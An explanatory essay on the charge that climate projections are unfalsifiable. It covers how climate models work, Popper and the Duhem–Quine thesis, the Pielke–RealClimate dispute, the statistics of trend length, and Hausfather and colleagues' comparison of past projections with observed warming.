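# Are climate projections unfalsifiable? The charge, the answers from philosophy of science, and what they imply for claims about AI

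## What a climate projection is and what falsifiability asks of it

A climate projection is an estimate of what the Earth's climate would do if greenhouse gas emissions, and other influences from outside the climate system, followed a stated path. Scientists make most projections with computer models, and governments use them when setting emissions targets. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would refute it. Critics charge that climate projections are unfalsifiable because they concern future decades, under conditions without a close precedent. Claims about the future of artificial intelligence attract the same charge.

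### How a global climate model works

The simplest climate models treat the planet as a single point. They set the sunlight the Earth absorbs equal to the heat it radiates to space and solve for the surface temperature, which a student can do by hand. Most of the projections in dispute come from far larger programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science*, modelling centres around the world maintain a few dozen state-of-the-art global models, some with more than a million lines of code.

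A model of this kind divides the atmosphere into boxes, typically about 100 km wide and stacked in about 50 layers, and does something similar for the ocean. Each box has values for properties such as temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. The model calculates how these values change over the next 10 to 30 minutes, as air, heat and moisture move between boxes. It uses equations for the conservation of momentum, mass and energy, and another relating the pressure, temperature and density of a gas. It repeats this calculation roughly two to five million times to simulate a century.

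Many processes that matter to climate are smaller than a grid box. A cloud, for example, may be only a kilometre across, too small for the equations on the grid to resolve. Modellers therefore write a parameterization, a simplified formula that estimates the combined effect of a small process from the values on the grid. *How does a climate model work?*, an explainer from a French modelling laboratory, gives the example of rain, for which the formulas estimate how much of the water vapour in a box condenses, how much of the condensed water falls, and how much of the falling rain evaporates on the way down. Such formulas rest partly on physical theory and partly on observations, and modellers tune them by adjusting some of the uncertain values to improve the fit with data. A climate model is therefore part accepted physics, such as the conservation of energy, and part engineering, and arguments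 about whether to trust a model are usually about the engineering.

### Forcing, sensitivity and the other terms

A forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance imposed from outside the climate system, in watts per square metre. Added carbon dioxide is a positive forcing, since it reduces the heat escaping to space. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 was a negative one: its particles reflected sunlight, and the atmosphere cooled and dried. The IPCC's *The Nature of Earth Science* (2007) cites that response as a key test of particular aspects of climate models. (The IPCC, or Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, is the United Nations body that assesses climate research.)

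Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius put it at several degrees Celsius. The reasoning fits in one line. Suppose the doubling adds a forcing of F watts per square metre, and suppose each degree of warming raises the planet's net heat loss to space by λ watts per square metre. Warming stops when the extra loss cancels the forcing, at

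ΔT = F / λ.

For illustration, if F = 4 and λ = 1.3, the warming is about 3 °C. If λ is 0.9, the same forcing yields 4.4 °C. Melting ice, water vapour and clouds all affect λ, so a doubtful cloud formula can greatly change a global projection.

The oceans take centuries to warm fully, so the eventual warming is a poor guide to what anyone will measure soon. The transient climate response (TCR) is more practical. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Annex VII* (2021), a glossary, defines the TCR as the warming in an idealized experiment at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled, after rising by 1% a year for 70 years. A model with a sensitivity of 3 °C might show a little under 2 °C of warming in year 70, with the rest coming later.

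Global temperature also varies when no outside forcing changes. During an El Niño, for example, warm water spreads across the surface of the tropical Pacific and the global average rises for a year or so. Climate scientists call such fluctuations internal variability, and they need to know its size before they can tell a trend from a fluctuation. The thermometer record is too short, and too affected by changing forcings, for them to measure it cleanly, so they often estimate it from long model runs with outside conditions held at pre-industrial levels. The standard for comparing models with observations therefore comes partly from models.

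An ensemble is a set of runs considered together. Fifty runs of one model from slightly different starting states show how far internal variability alone can spread the results. Runs of one model with different values in its parameterizations show how much those values affect the results, and runs of different models add the effect of different designs. The largest ensemble of different models comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres carry out the same experiments with the same inputs and pool the results. In one experiment, every centre simulates the climate since 1850 using the same records of greenhouse gases, sunlight and volcanic eruptions. Most of the published debate draws on models from three of the project's numbered generations, CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6. *Guest post* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30 centres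 expect to contribute to CMIP7, which is now under way.

### Why a projection begins with "if"

A climate projection is a conditional prediction of how the climate will respond if emissions follow a particular path. Modellers take the emissions as given because no climate model can calculate how much coal people will burn in 2060. The IPCC glossary defines a climate prediction as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, whereas a projection depends on a scenario whose social and technological assumptions may never come true.

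CMIP7 shows how much a projection depends on the emissions it assumes. Its designers wrote seven scenarios, which Dingley and colleagues stress are not forecasts. One keeps 2025 policies unchanged, one has governments rolling them back, and others cut emissions at various speeds. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, gives early estimates of the warming each would bring by 2100, relative to pre-industrial times. They range from 1.6 °C to 3.3 °C, with 2.9 °C for a scenario close to present policy. The spread reflects different choices about energy and land. How the climate will respond is also uncertain. On the 2.9 °C path, Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 at one in four.

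A climate projection is a conditional statement, so it is false only if its "if" part comes true and its "then" part does not. Suppose a model projects 3.3 °C of warming on a high-emissions path, but the world cuts its emissions and warming reaches only 2 °C. That result neither refutes nor confirms the projection, because the emissions it assumed did not occur. Anyone testing an old projection must first compare the real forcings with the assumed ones.

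People often miss this point in public argument. The highest scenario in the previous generation led to about 4.7 °C of warming, and the designers of CMIP7 dropped it because cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions had made it implausible. Dingley and colleagues note that the change prompted misleading commentary, including some from US president Donald Trump. But the judgement that emissions will not follow that path is about economics and politics, and it does not change the claim about what would happen if they did.

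A weather forecast is a different kind of claim from a climate projection. A forecaster starts with the best available estimate of the atmosphere today and tries to predict its actual course over some days. A modeller making a long projection usually starts from a state that is only typical of the period, and asks how the statistics of the weather would shift as the forcing changed. Because of chaos, tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. This rules out forecasting the storms of a particular week decades ahead, but it need not disturb the averages, which depend on background conditions such as sunlight and greenhouse gases. The IPCC's *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007) makes a comparison with age at death: nobody can predict the age at which a particular man will die, but the average for a country is easy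 to state with confidence.

Even a perfect model would therefore not reproduce the record year by year, because its El Niños would occur in different years from the real ones. Modellers require that the gap between simulation and observation be no larger than internal variability would produce, so only a larger gap can refute a projection.

### Popper's criterion

The demand for falsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In a lecture, Popper (1957, *Science*) traced it to Vienna in 1919, where admirers of Sigmund Freud and of the psychologist Alfred Adler were finding confirmation of their theories everywhere. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could explain the first man's act by repression and the second's by sublimation, while an Adlerian could explain both by feelings of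 inferiority. Popper concluded that it was a weakness of both theories that they could explain any behaviour.

Popper's contrasting example was Einstein's theory of gravitation. It implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars near the sun's edge should look slightly displaced. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed an eclipse in 1919 to test this. Without Einstein's theory, almost everyone would have expected a different result. Popper held that the theory would have been refuted if the displacement had been absent. He called such predictions risky and counted only them as support for a theory. On this view, a good theory "forbids certain things to happen", and the more it forbids, the better it is.

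Two points in the lecture apply to climate projections. Popper treated testability as a matter of degree, so a projection with a narrow range is more testable than one with a wide range, though both may be falsifiable. He also did not require that the decisive measurement be easy to make. The instruments of 1919 could not settle the eclipse question with complete certainty, but Popper thought it was enough that a refutation was clearly possible.

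### Why a failed prediction does not say what is wrong

Popper's account of the eclipse makes refutation look simple. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already explained, early in the twentieth century, why it seldom is. No theory yields a prediction by itself. A physicist must add auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instruments work as expected and that nothing unknown is interfering. In outline:

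(theory and assumption 1 and assumption 2 and …) → predicted observation.

If the predicted observation fails to appear, it follows only that at least one of the premises used to predict it is false. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended this argument from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. Quine thought that people could keep any belief by changing enough of their others, though in practice they prefer the smallest change that makes their beliefs fit the observations again.

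The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares two cases from astronomy. In the nineteenth century, Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so they proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Vulcan did not exist; this time Newton's theory was at fault, and the anomaly had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity.

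A climate projection comes with many auxiliary assumptions. The forcings must have been roughly what the modellers assumed, and the estimate of internal variability must be sound. Even the observed temperature is heavily processed. Researchers merge thousands of station records, remove the jumps that a new thermometer or a nearby building causes, and fill in regions with few stations. If the model and the record disagree, the mistake may lie in any of these assumptions or processing steps.

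The error may also lie in the model, in which case modellers have to work out where. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue that they will often be unable to, because they have adjusted each component to make up for the limitations of the others. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's climate entry cites several authors who point to errors that modellers did track down. On either view, the search for the error starts with a mismatch.

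### Three complaints that people run together

"Unfalsifiable" can stand for three different objections to climate projections, and an answer to one may be useless against another.

Calling a claim unfalsifiable can mean that no observation could refute it, as Popper said of Freud's and Adler's theories. In this strict sense, the charge is hard to sustain against a numerical projection. If a model projects 3 °C of warming over a century on a given path of forcings, and the forcings follow that path but the century ends no warmer than it began, the projection is wrong. The charge is stronger as a matter of degree, because a wide range of projected warming, widened further by internal variability, may rule out very little over ten or fifteen years.

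Another complaint is that the refuting observation would come too late. A projection for 2100 is falsifiable by Popper's standard, because temperature measurements in 2100 could contradict it, but that doesn't help a government deciding now. Nor can anyone speed up the test. Earth scientists cannot perform controlled experiments on the whole planet, as the IPCC conceded in 2007, though a full test of climate hypotheses might ideally require them. People who make this complaint already grant that the projection is falsifiable. They want a reason to rely on it before the result is in, and that reason has to come from evidence available today.

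The last complaint is that defenders explain away every failure, which concerns conduct more than logic. Popper's example was Marxism. He argued that its early predictions were testable and turned out false, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. A critic cannot consistently make both this complaint and the complaint about irrefutability about the same claim, because a claim that no observation could contradict has no failures to explain away.

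The Duhem–Quine thesis makes it hard to tell when a scientist is explaining away a failed prediction, because blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes the right response. Astronomers proposed both Neptune and Vulcan to save Newton's theory, but each proposal named something that others could look for, and people looked. When a climate scientist blames a mismatch on the temperature record or the assumed forcings, we can ask whether anyone could check that explanation without relying on the projection being defended, and whether anyone has.

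## The charge that climate models are consistent with anything

Part of the case against climate models comes from an argument about nuclear waste. In the early 1990s, American agencies relied on computer models to predict how radioactive material might spread from a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, and many scientists called such models "verified" or "validated". In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) objected to both words. Most of their examples came from groundwater and geochemistry, but they meant the argument to cover climate models too, and said it no doubt applied to many economic and artificial intelligence models.

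### Why nobody can verify a model of nature

Verifying a model means showing that it is true. Oreskes and colleagues argued that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where every symbol has a fixed meaning and nothing from outside can interfere. A model of nature is open because its results depend on things the modeller has not measured or thought of. For instance, a groundwater model needs the porosity of the rock everywhere, but hydrologists have measured it at only a few points, usually on a much smaller scale than the model's grid.

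If an open model disagrees with the observations, the Duhem–Quine problem arises and the modeller may be unable to find the faulty part. If it agrees, the modeller is not much better off. Several different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel, often without anyone being able to tell. Reasoning from agreement to truth has the form

if the model is true, we will observe E; we observe E; therefore the model is true.

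Concluding that a model is true because its predictions match observations is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since something else could have produced the same observations. Oreskes and colleagues accepted only that agreement confirms a model, meaning that it makes the model more probable, and that confirmation grows with the number and variety of tests. They thought models were useful mainly as guides to further research.

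The argument that models cannot be verified supports the charge of unfalsifiability less than critics suppose. Oreskes and colleagues acknowledged that the same reasoning applies to every scientific hypothesis. The argument also addresses whether models can be proved true, rather than whether they can be refuted. Oreskes and colleagues wrote that a model that fails to reproduce the data must be faulty somewhere, and in a note they agreed with Popper that a theory can in principle be proved false but not proved true.

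Oreskes and colleagues reported more damaging evidence about modellers' habits. Hydrologists would often split their data in two, tune the model on one half and compare it with the other, calling the comparison "verification". The fit was usually poor, so they tuned the model again, and the second half of the data became part of the tuning. Oreskes and colleagues called the result "forced empirical adequacy". They also cited a review of five groundwater models whose predictions researchers had later compared with what happened, and none had been accurate. This supports the complaint that defenders explain away every failure, although the evidence is about groundwater models, and climate models need to be examined separately.

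### Pielke's question

In February 2008 the historian of science Spencer Weart wrote a guest post, *Antarctica is Cold?*, for RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists. Weart (2008) denied that reports of cooling in parts of Antarctica contradicted climate models. The Southern Ocean mixes heat down to great depths, so its surface warms slowly, and models had shown this since the 1980s.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. replied the next day in *The Consistent-With Game* (Pielke 2008). He complained that RealClimate had by then declared every possible eight-year temperature trend, almost any trend in the tropics, and a wide range of behaviour in storms and El Niños consistent with climate models. He had repeatedly asked what would contradict the models, and now asked again: "Specifically what behavior of what variables over what time scales?" Pielke was unsure whether the models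 were falsifiable at all, and feared that scientists who presented them as incapable of error would lose the public's trust when a prediction failed. He was not arguing against climate policy, and said in the post that he supported strong action both to limit climate change and to adapt to it.

Pielke also wrote that an infinite number of things are not inconsistent with the models' predictions. This is true of every theory. Einstein's theory of gravitation, for example, is consistent with any amount of rain in Vienna. Popper's test is whether a theory rules out some possible observations. Pielke's view that being "consistent with" observations is weak support for a model is more defensible. A scientist who says only that an observation is consistent with a model has reported that the observation doesn't contradict it, and almost no observation would contradict a vague enough model.

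Weart had a good answer to the suspicion that scientists had made up the explanation for Antarctica afterwards. In 1988, two decades before the argument, the modellers Kirk Bryan and Syukuro Manabe, with colleagues, had published a simulation in which the sea surface around Antarctica did not warm over 50 years and even cooled slightly. But the post overstated how well a cold Antarctica fitted the models. One reader pointed out that the 21 models in the IPCC's 2007 report projected between 1.4 and 5 °C of warming there by the end of the century, so a lasting cooling would have contradicted them.

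A year later, a new study found that Antarctica had warmed over a longer period. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that RealClimate had accepted the cooling without concern and now accepted the warming just as readily. RealClimate (2009) replied to critics of the study that the recent cooling was still in the data, and that the researchers had set it in a longer and larger context. The two findings do not conflict, because a place can cool for some decades within a longer period of warming. Still, the exchange shows why Pielke wanted scientists to name the variable and the period beforehand.

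### Risky predictions and the missing verification period

Some critics grant that projections are falsifiable but object that the tests so far have been too easy. The blogger Larry Kummer took up Popper's demand for risky predictions in *Insights from Karl Popper*, a 2016 guest essay on the climatologist Judith Curry's website, and argued that continued warming is not one. The world has been warming since the late nineteenth century, so someone who knew nothing about greenhouse gases would guess that it will go on warming. A projection of faster warming late in this century would be risky, but nobody can check it yet. Kummer also discounted hindcasts, because the modellers already had the data, and proposed rerunning old models with the forcings that had occurred since they were built.

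However, how risky a prediction is depends on when it is made. Continued warming was an obvious guess in 2016, but much less obvious when Arrhenius calculated the effect of carbon dioxide in the 1890s, before most of the warming had happened. And models project the rate and geographical pattern of warming as well as its direction, which someone extending a line on a graph cannot do.

Some of the critics' best material comes from climate scientists. In a 2007 paper, the statistician Claudia Tebaldi and the climate scientist Reto Knutti wrote that projections over decades and longer have no verification period, and that strictly "there will never be any, even if we wait for a century". Forecasters measure skill by comparing many forecasts with what happened. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a thousand different days, we can count whether it rained on about 700 of them.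 We can't do this for the climate of the 2090s, which will happen only once. A single outcome also cannot strictly disprove a probabilistic forecast, since even an accurate forecast leaves some chance of a result outside its range.

A 2016 essay in Public Discourse, an online journal, quoted the passage and concluded that nobody can claim a scientific basis for believing in global warming. That goes well beyond what Tebaldi and Knutti wrote. They concluded that confidence in the models has to come from other sources, and discussed what those might be. Their point about single outcomes would also apply to any measurement with a margin of error. In practice, scientists decide how improbable a result must be before they reject a hypothesis, and they can do the same for a trend.

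The physicist Valerio Lucarini had conceded even more in *Towards a definition of climate science* (2002). He held that the usual criteria for validating a theory do not apply to the climate, because there is no laboratory and because natural variability, in both the model and the world, makes it hard to tell whether a model has passed a test. Yet he did not think this made climate science bad science, and he thought that a bad enough result could still show that a model does not work. As an example of a proper answer, he cited a published estimate that gave a 90% chance of between 1.7 and 4.9 °C of warming from 1990 to 2100. That range leaves open whether the warming will be manageable or disastrous, but if the century passed without warming, the forecaster would have to count the estimate as a very bad miss.

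Both sides of these arguments invoke Popper. The social scientist Warren Pearce (2013) observed that sceptics who call climate science unfalsifiable often see themselves as defending real science, and he thought it a mistake to dismiss them as anti-science. Lawson, by contrast, used Popper to support the mainstream view in *Climate Science & Falsifiability*. Mercer (2018) studied such appeals in the media and on websites in *Why Popper can’t resolve the debate over global warming*. Mercer found that critics, mainly conservatives, used a simplified Popper to set unrealistic standards and so manufacture doubt, but that prominent supporters of climate science often invoked him in a similar way. Both sides accept that a scientific claim must risk refutation, but they disagree about how long to wait and how large a mismatch to tolerate, and Popper's criterion doesn't specify either.

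### How long a trend has to be

The numbers come from statistics. Suppose the underlying warming is 0.2 °C per decade, and that each year's temperature also departs from the trend at random, typically by 0.1 °C. Someone who fits a straight line to n years of data will not recover exactly 0.2. The typical error of the fitted trend, its standard error, is

SE = σ / √(n(n² − 1)/12),

where σ is the yearly noise, here 0.1 °C. The formula gives the error per year, so we multiply by ten to get it per decade. Because n enters as a cube under the root, the error shrinks quickly as the record grows.

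| Length of record | Standard error (°C per decade) | Chance of measuring no warming when the true rate is 0.2 °C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 0.15 | about 1 in 10 |
| 15 years | 0.06 | about 1 in 2,500 |
| 30 years | 0.02 | practically none |

The standard error of an eight-year trend is nearly as large as the trend, so a flat period of that length is unremarkable. Over thirty years, the trend is more than nine times its standard error.

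In the real climate, however, warm years tend to follow warm years. An El Niño can raise two calendar years together, and slow ocean changes last longer. Correlated years contain less independent information, which lengthens the wait. For example, if half of each year's departure carries over into the next, the standard error over 15 years rises from 0.06 to about 0.09 °C per decade, and the chance of a flat 15 years rises to about 1 in 80.

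Measured temperatures behave much as this calculation suggests. A month before Pielke's post, Schmidt and Rahmstorf (2008), in *Uncertainty, noise and the art of model-data comparison*, fitted a trend to every eight-year stretch of a global temperature record. The trends averaged about 0.19 °C per decade, with a standard deviation of 0.17. They wrote that an eight-year trend would be clearly outside this distribution only if it was above 0.5 °C per decade or below −0.2. So Pielke exaggerated when he said that every possible eight-year trend was acceptable, but eight years of data can rule out very little. Schmidt and Rahmstorf estimated that a meaningful test needs about 15 years of data for global surface temperature, and many decades for a small, noisy region such as Antarctica.

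They also warned against expecting the real world to match the average of many model runs closely, and used dice to explain why. The average of 100 throws of a fair die will be close to 3.5, give or take 0.17. If another die then comes up 5, the result is far outside that margin, but nobody would call the die loaded. The average over many model runs is like the average over many throws, because internal variability largely cancels out, whereas the real world is like a single throw. It should fall within the spread of individual runs, but it need not be close to their average.

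Santer, Mears and colleagues (2011), in *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes*, estimated how long a record is needed to identify human influence on the temperature of the lower troposphere, the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere, which satellites have observed since 1979. In one satellite record, trends over ten-year periods ranged from −0.05 to +0.44 °C per decade, while those over twenty-year periods all lay between 0.15 and 0.25. Santer and colleagues divided the average observed trend by the spread of trends in simulations from 22 CMIP3 models with no change in forcing. The ratio was about 1 for ten years and more than 3.9 for 32 years. Beyond 17 years, the average observed trend always exceeded 95% of the trends that the models produced through internal variability alone, so they gave 17 years as the minimum length of record.

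The noise in this comparison comes from models, so a sceptic may suspect circular reasoning. Santer and colleagues found that if the real noise over 32 years were 50% larger than in the models, the ratio would still be above 2.6. Over periods of 5 to 20 years, where they could compare the models with observations, the models were if anything slightly too variable.

It takes seventeen years to tell warming from no warming, and longer to show that a model warms too fast. In the simple calculation above, distinguishing a true trend of 0.1 °C per decade from a projected 0.2 °C takes about 1.6 times as long as distinguishing no trend from 0.2 °C. A critic who correctly believes a projection is exaggerated could therefore have to wait well over two decades to prove it from the global trend alone.

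Given these estimates, the answer to Pielke's question is that a projection would be refuted if the global average temperature failed to rise over two or three decades while the forcings rose as assumed. The complaint that no observation could refute a projection is therefore wrong. Some critics even claim that observations have already refuted the models. The atmospheric scientist John Christy wrote to Pielke that the models had failed a test on the warming of the tropical troposphere. Whether or not he was right, his claim presupposes that the models are falsifiable.

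Checking the rate at which a model warms only partly answers the complaint that the test comes too late. Nobody has to wait until 2100 to do it, but a model may warm correctly for thirty years and then go wrong. Oreskes and colleagues had warned that input errors too small to affect a model's fit with the past can grow large over longer periods. A waiting time before judging a projection helps prevent scientists from explaining failures away only if they state it in advance and keep to it.

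### Evidence that comes in degrees

Among the first to answer Pielke was David Benson, a retired computer scientist, who commented under the post that scientists reason less like Popper than like Bayesians. A Bayesian starts with some degree of belief in each of two hypotheses and asks how probable each makes the evidence. In symbols,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if H) / P(evidence if K).

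Statisticians call the last fraction the Bayes factor. Suppose H is a true warming rate of 0.2 °C per decade, K is no warming at all, and thermometers show a flat trend. With the independent noise used above, eight flat years favour K by about 2.3 to 1. Fifteen flat years favour it by about 270 to 1, or by about 12 to 1 if the noise is correlated as in the earlier example. A short flat spell is therefore weak evidence against the projection, and a defender who dismisses it altogether is also making a mistake.

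By the same arithmetic, a vague forecast gains less support when it is right. Suppose one forecaster says that the trend will lie between −0.3 and 0.7 °C per decade, and another says between 0.1 and 0.3, each treating every value in the range as equally likely. A result of 0.2 is consistent with both forecasts, but the second forecaster put five times as much probability on values near 0.2, so the result favours the second over the first by 5 to 1. A model that really was consistent with anything could never gain much support by being right. This answers Pielke's sound point about faint praise, because we now judge a model by how strongly it led us to expect an observation rather than by whether the observation is consistent with it.

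Bayesian reasoning also helps when conclusive evidence would arrive late, because each observation counts as soon as it comes in and a government can act on odds. But when another commenter asked Benson how improbable an observation would have to be before it disproved the models, Benson replied that Bayesian reasoning never disproves anything. Any threshold must then come from outside Bayesian reasoning, presumably from how much harm a wrong judgement would do. Benson also admitted that when the models failed to match tropical temperatures, his reaction was that they must lack some of the physics and that modellers would build new ones, which made the models a moving target. We can use Bayes's rule to work out how much an observation should count against a model, but the rule does not stop anyone from replacing the model and starting the count again.

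### Testing the consensus without the models

Naomi Oreskes, first author on the 1994 paper, returned to the problem in 2007, this time to defend climate science. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, she asked how we know that the scientists are not wrong. She denied that there is a single scientific method to check them against, and went through several accounts of good science in turn.

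Induction means generalising from many cases, and for this she pointed to some 150 years of thermometer readings, which showed a rise of about 0.6 to 0.7 °C. Deduction means deriving a prediction and checking it. In 1980 Manabe predicted from theory that warming would be strongest near the poles, because melting ice exposes darker ground and water that absorb more sunlight. An international assessment in 2004 found that this had happened in the Arctic. This successful prediction answers Kummer better than the warming itself does, because nobody would have reached it by extending the past temperature trend.

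Oreskes did not treat such successes as proof. In the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis thought doctors were carrying matter from corpses to women in childbirth, and predicted that fewer women would die if the doctors washed their hands. Fewer died, but germs had caused the deaths, and his prediction was right only because the matter carried germs.

For that reason she gave weight to what the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell called consilience, the agreement of independent kinds of evidence. Thermometers, tree rings, ice cores, boreholes and corals all indicate warming. Each has weaknesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, for example, that tree rings depend on rainfall and soil as well as temperature. But thermometers do not share that weakness, so it is hard to imagine a single error that would affect all the evidence. Finally, she asked which explanation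 fits best. Natural variability could in principle produce warming, but anyone who attributes the warming to it has to explain why carbon dioxide had so little effect, contrary to basic physics, and why temperatures happened to rise at the same time as carbon dioxide.

She conceded that tuning can make models "refutation-proof", and thought some scepticism would be healthy if models were the only evidence. But she argued that there is other evidence. Arrhenius predicted warming without a computer, and one could throw out every climate model and still accept that people are changing the climate. She also named discoveries that would count against that conclusion, such as a basic mistake about the importance of carbon dioxide.

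This is a strong reply to the complaint about lateness, because all of the evidence is available now. However, it supports a more modest claim than the one critics of projections attack. Oreskes defined the consensus as the view that the climate is changing and that human activities are at least part of the reason. She left open how fast and how much it will change, which are the questions governments use the models to answer.

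## Old projections checked against later temperatures

Modellers have published dated projections of global temperature since 1970, and most are now old enough to check. Kummer proposed rerunning old models with the forcings that had actually occurred. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) pursued the same aim more simply, by comparing the published projections with later temperatures and using arithmetic to allow for wrong assumptions about forcing.

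### The seventeen projections

Hausfather and colleagues searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave the global average temperature for at least two dates and the future carbon dioxide concentrations the modellers assumed. They found 11 papers containing 14 projections. From the mid-1990s, most such work fed into the IPCC's reports, so they added the main projection from each of the first three reports, for a total of 17. They left the fourth report, from 2007, out of the main count because ten years of data were too few to judge it.

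They compared each projection with five temperature records, starting in the year it was published, so no modeller could have tuned a model to the test data. The comparison ended in 2017, because their estimates of the real forcings ended then, or earlier if the projection ended earlier. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero.

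They also gave each projection a skill score. Leaving aside the treatment of uncertainty, it amounts to

skill = 1 − |projected trend − observed trend| / |observed trend|.

A perfect projection scores 1 and a forecast of no change scores 0. A projection of twice the observed warming also scores 0, since it misses by as much as a forecast of no change.

On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, and the average skill was 0.69. Four projected too much warming: one by the economist William Nordhaus (1977), one by Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson (1981), and two of the three scenarios that the NASA climate scientist James Hansen published in 1988. Three projected too little: one by Ichtiaque Rasool and Schneider (1971), one of the two in a 1981 paper by Hansen, and Hansen's remaining 1988 scenario.

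### Warming per unit of forcing

A projection can miss because the model responds wrongly to a forcing, or because the modellers fed it the wrong forcing. In eight of the 17 projections, the assumed forcing grew significantly faster or slower than the best estimates of the real one. To separate the two kinds of error, Hausfather and colleagues calculated an implied TCR for each projection and for the real climate:

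implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF.

Here ΔT is the warming over the period, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 watts per square metre (W/m²).

Suppose a modeller projected 0.30 °C of warming per decade, assuming that forcing would grow by 0.60 W/m² per decade. Forcing actually grew by 0.40 W/m² per decade, and the world warmed by 0.20 °C per decade. The projection's implied TCR is 3.7 × 0.30 / 0.60 = 1.85 °C, and that of the real climate is 3.7 × 0.20 / 0.40 = 1.85 °C. The forecast was 50% too warm, but the model's response to forcing was right. If forcing had grown by 0.60 W/m² as assumed and the world had still warmed by only 0.20 °C, the observed TCR would have been 1.23 °C, and the model's response to forcing would have been too strong.

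On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Three were not, each for a different reason.

Rasool and Schneider's model responded far too weakly, with a climate sensitivity of only 0.8 °C. In *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, a post about the study he co-authored, Gavin Schmidt (2019) says this was because the model did not let the stratosphere adjust to the added carbon dioxide and left out the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider pointed out the mistakes in 1975, long before the temperature record could have revealed them.

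J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection matched observed temperatures closely, with a skill of 0.91, but only because its overly strong temperature response offset its underestimate of forcing. Its skill on implied TCR, which accounts for the error in forcing, was 0.41.

The third failure, Hansen's Scenario C, was probably caused by the measure, which divides warming by the change in forcing. Forcing in that scenario stayed roughly constant after 2000, but the ocean responds slowly, so the climate keeps warming for some time after forcing levels off. Dividing that warming by almost no extra forcing gives too high a value. The same model passed in Hansen's other two scenarios.

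Several other projections from the 1970s had a milder form of Mitchell's problem. They left out the delay in warming caused by the ocean, which exaggerated the temperature response. They also included only carbon dioxide, which understated the total forcing. These two errors partly cancelled, which Oreskes and colleagues had warned in 1994 can happen in a model.

The 14 successes among the 17 projections were also not all independent. Three of the projections came from one model. Among the earliest projections, Mitchell's and Syukuro Manabe's shared a sensitivity of 2.3 °C, and those of three other authors shared 2.4 °C, according to a critique by the economist Ross McKitrick (2020) on Judith Curry's website. The 17 also leave out a 1976 paper by Reid Bryson and Gerald Dittberner. According to the IPCC's 2007 report, that paper associated rising carbon dioxide with falling temperatures, because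 burning fuel also releases particles that reflect sunlight. Adding it as a failure would make the count 14 out of 18.

### Hansen's three scenarios

The best-known of these projections became public in the summer of 1988, when Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99% sure the world was already warming because of human activity. He showed results from Hansen, Fung and colleagues (1988), *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies*. Forcing grew exponentially in Scenario A, grew roughly in a straight line in Scenario B, and stopped growing after 2000 in Scenario C. The paper called B the most plausible, although Hansen described A as "business as usual" in his testimony.

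On the thirtieth anniversary of the testimony, RealClimate compared the scenarios with what had happened since 1984, when the assumed forcings began. Its later page, *Model-Observation Comparisons*, extends the temperature trends to 2025. The observed trends below come from NASA's record.

| | Forcing compared with the real one | Trend 1984–2017 (°C per decade) | Trend 1984–2025 (°C per decade) |
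|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | almost double | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Scenario B | 20–30% too high | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Scenario C | about 40% too low | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Observed | | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Scenario B had about the right amount of carbon dioxide. The excess came mostly from methane and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant gases that governments agreed to restrict in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Hansen's group had designed the scenarios in 1983, before any such agreement.

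Critics focused on Scenario A. In testimony to Congress in 1998, Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the Cato Institute, compared temperatures with that scenario alone and called the forecast "an astounding failure". Skeptical Science's *What do we learn from James Hansen's 1988 prediction?* quotes the testimony. Even *Thoughts on Hansen et al 1988*, a post on Climate Audit, a blog known for attacking mainstream climate research, said that Michaels should have shown the other two scenarios.

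Scenario B is the fair test of Hansen's model. Hausfather and colleagues found that it projected about 54% more warming than occurred between 1988 and 2017, and that its forcing grew 27% too fast. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21% that the forcing does not explain. That excess is within the uncertainties, so the projection counts as consistent with observations, but it suggests that the model was somewhat too sensitive. Hansen's model had a climate sensitivity of 4.2 °C, and according to RealClimate, one with 3.6 °C would probably have matched better. Pielke was right about the temperatures when he commented under Schmidt's post that the Hansen forecasts "ran hot".

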